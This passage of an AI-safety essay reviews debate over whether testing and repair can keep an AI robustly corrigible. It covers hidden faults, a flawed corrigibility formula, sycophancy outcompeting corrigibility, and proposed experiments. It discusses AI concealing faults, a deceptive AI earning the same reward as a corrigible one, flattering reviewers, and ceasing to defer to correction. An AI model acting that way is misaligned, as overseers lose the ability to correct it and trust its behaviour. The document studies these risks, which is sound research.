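Good test results would not establish that a nearly corrigible AI becomes more corrigible. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and tests can reveal 90 of them. If each round of repair removes half the visible faults, fewer than one visible fault remains after seven rounds, along with the 10 hidden ones. If a fifth of the repairs only hide a fault, the test results are the same, but about 28 hidden faults remain. The repair process does not remove hidden faults, just as the off-switch game did not select for competent reviewers when every proposal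 was harmless.

Some repairs do reduce faults they did not target. For example, training Claude to give ethical advice also reduced its misbehaviour in separate audits. But those audits were much closer to mild test conditions than to the harsher conditions that a repair would eventually have to withstand.

### Replies and the case for gradual testing

One commenter on Gillen's post asked why an AI couldn't start to notice a problem and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed that it could, but expected the AI to change quickly in most cases, because someone who notices that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. The commenter replied that people often take years to change a habit, and that those who lose their religious faith tend to do so in stages. Gillen accepted loss of faith as a decent analogy, with developers as the pastor who sometimes catches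 the doubts in time. Gradual change would give a restoring force time to act.

Another commenter defended gradual testing. Once a ship performs well on the lake, its builders can take it out to sea for half an hour on a calm day, study the sensor readings, and go a little further next time. They can also put joints in warm seawater to produce ten years' worth of rust in a month, then measure the joints' strength. Every field of safety engineering has to extrapolate like this, and a capable AI could do more and more of the work.

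Gillen considers a similar proposal, in which developers keep testing and retraining an AI as it gradually takes on research and self-improvement. Gillen expects this to fail because an AI that discovers it would rather not be corrigible may be clever enough to hide that. Reading the AI's written reasoning might not help, since the AI may not yet have had the thought that would reveal the problem, and retraining could remove the worrying text without removing its cause.

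The corrosion test partly supports Gillen. Engineers know to test rusted joints because they understand how ships fail, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how goals change. Gradual testing can still help if each step is small enough that developers can notice a failure and recover from it. The commenter who proposed gradual testing also worried that developers would rush it.

The same commenter argued that uncertainty could preserve corrigibility, because strong enough evidence will change a good reasoner's mind however confident it is. Thirty bits of evidence, for example, would shift its odds by a factor of about a billion. If people urgently want to shut the AI down and it can't explain why, it should suspect that it has misunderstood them. Gillen objected that an AI that defers only while it has something to learn will eventually stop deferring. The commenter conceded that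 such an AI would come to disregard unreasonable corrections, but thought people only needed it to accept reasonable ones. However, if developers had made a mistake in the AI's standard of reasonableness, they would also need it to accept corrections it considered unreasonable.

Gillen concludes that repeated testing and repair will almost certainly fail to produce robust corrigibility. Gillen bases this estimate on imagining possible faults and judging how many would escape notice, and admits that this method could be biased in either direction. The argument is more convincing as a reason why passing tests can't show that a basin exists than as evidence that hidden faults are numerous and catastrophic.

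### Harms's second thoughts

Conversations with Gillen and others led Harms to publish several criticisms of CAST in November 2025. Harms still considers corrigibility the best available target, but now thinks the basin metaphor makes the plan look easier than it is.

The picture of a ball rolling downhill assumes that similar designs are similarly corrigible. But a small change to a model's weights can greatly change how corrigible it is, and a small gain in corrigibility may require a very different model. Harms imagines a case in which neural networks can become almost corrigible but never completely so. Such a network would seem to be near the bottom of the basin, yet reaching the bottom would require a different architecture, and a change that large could easily put the design outside the basin.

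Harms also now expects developers to run out of visible problems well before an AI is robustly corrigible, unless they have a much better theory of how minds work. An engineer who stops an engine from grinding can check the repair by running the engine in normal use, but checking a very powerful AI that way could be catastrophic.

Another flaw concerned Harms's attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. Under the formula, an AI should maximise a person's power, which the formula measures by comparing two imagined cases. In the first, the person acts on randomly drawn values. In the second, they act on the values they really have, which are also a random draw. The formula scores both outcomes by the values from the first case and subtracts the second score from the first.

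Suppose there are two equally likely sets of values. Getting what one set favours is worth +1 under that set and −1 under the other, and a disaster is worth −10 under both. The formula gives an AI that always obeys an average score of 1. It gives 5.5 to an AI that obeys when people act on values they don't have and causes a disaster when they act on their real values. Since people mostly act on their real values, the AI with the higher score would usually cause a disaster.

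This failure matters for the basin claim because a proof of attraction usually needs a measure of distance that shrinks over time. Byrnes had made the related point that developers could train directly for corrigibility if they had a reliable way to measure it, but that a deceptive AI can take the same actions as a corrigible one and get the same reward.

### When flattery earns more reward

One commenter, replying to Harms's criticisms, suggested that ordinary training might push AI out of the basin because reviewers may rate *sycophantic* behaviour, which tells people what they want to hear, slightly higher than corrigible behaviour. As an AI becomes more capable, it could get better at being corrigible or at pleasing reviewers. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that the second would happen by default.

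Even a small advantage would let sycophancy spread. Under the replicator dynamics, a sycophantic pattern that earns 0.01 more than a corrigible one grows from 1 per cent of behaviour to 50 per cent in about 460 units of time. Corrigibility would then not be an equilibrium of training, however willing the AI was to be corrected at the start. The commenter suggested that developers could stop updating the part of an AI that evaluates outcomes before the AI becomes skilled enough at flattery, and let its knowledge and skill continue to grow.

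Christiano's act-based agent tries to do what its overseer prefers, but if its developers estimate those preferences from ratings, it may learn that overseers prefer flattery. To correct this, someone would have to notice that what reviewers reward differs from what they would want on reflection.

### Human values may need a basin too

Even a perfectly corrigible AI may not lead to a good outcome, because the people who correct it can be wrong about what matters. Wei Dai (2022) points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent whose values may be distorted. The overseer might put too much weight on a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or adopt risky new technologies without enough thought. To conclude that corrigible AI is safe, one seemingly has to assume that this combined agent will move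 towards better values.

Such a basin around human values would also weaken the case for corrigibility, because developers could give an AI approximately correct values directly and expect those values to become more accurate.

One commenter on Dai's post guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and very narrow in others. A system that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning could correct itself if it starts with good enough methods and removes mistakes faster than it adds them, which is the same condition as in the calculation with faulty dispositions. Another commenter argued that corrigibility at least avoids making the wrong values permanent, since people can change their minds later. Dai was not convinced, because overseers with bad habits of thought could still make their mistakes permanent through a corrigible AI.

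### What would count as evidence of a restoring force

Almost nobody has tested these arguments. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms noted that the proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal had led to essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it in practice.

A direct test would plant known faults in copies of a mostly corrigible model, such as resistance to correction on one subject, without telling the teams who have to repair it. Some teams would use the model's help to find its faults and prepare training data for its successor, and others would work without it. If the model revealed its faults, and they shrank faster over several generations with its help than without it, this would support Christiano's claim of a restoring force. If both groups did equally well, the developers alone would be responsible for the improvement. If the model concealed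 the faults or passed them on to its successors, the result would count against both Christiano and Harms. Repeating the test with larger faults would show where the basin ends.

Researchers could test resistance to drift by adapting the retraining test proposed earlier, starting with an intact corrigible model and measuring its deference at intervals. Byrnes's objection predicts that small exceptions will appear and persist, even when the model is trying to stay corrigible. Shah's reply predicts that more capable models will keep their deference better.

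To test Gillen's objection, researchers could choose a major change in conditions beforehand and keep it secret from the developers. The developers would then repair every fault they could find under ordinary conditions. If failures under the changed conditions fell along with the visible ones, the repairs would be reaching hidden faults. If the visible failures fell to zero and the others did not fall, the developers would have run out of evidence, as Gillen expects.

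Bad results from any of these tests would be more informative than good ones, since a model that recognised the experiment might reveal its faults or accept correction only because researchers were watching.
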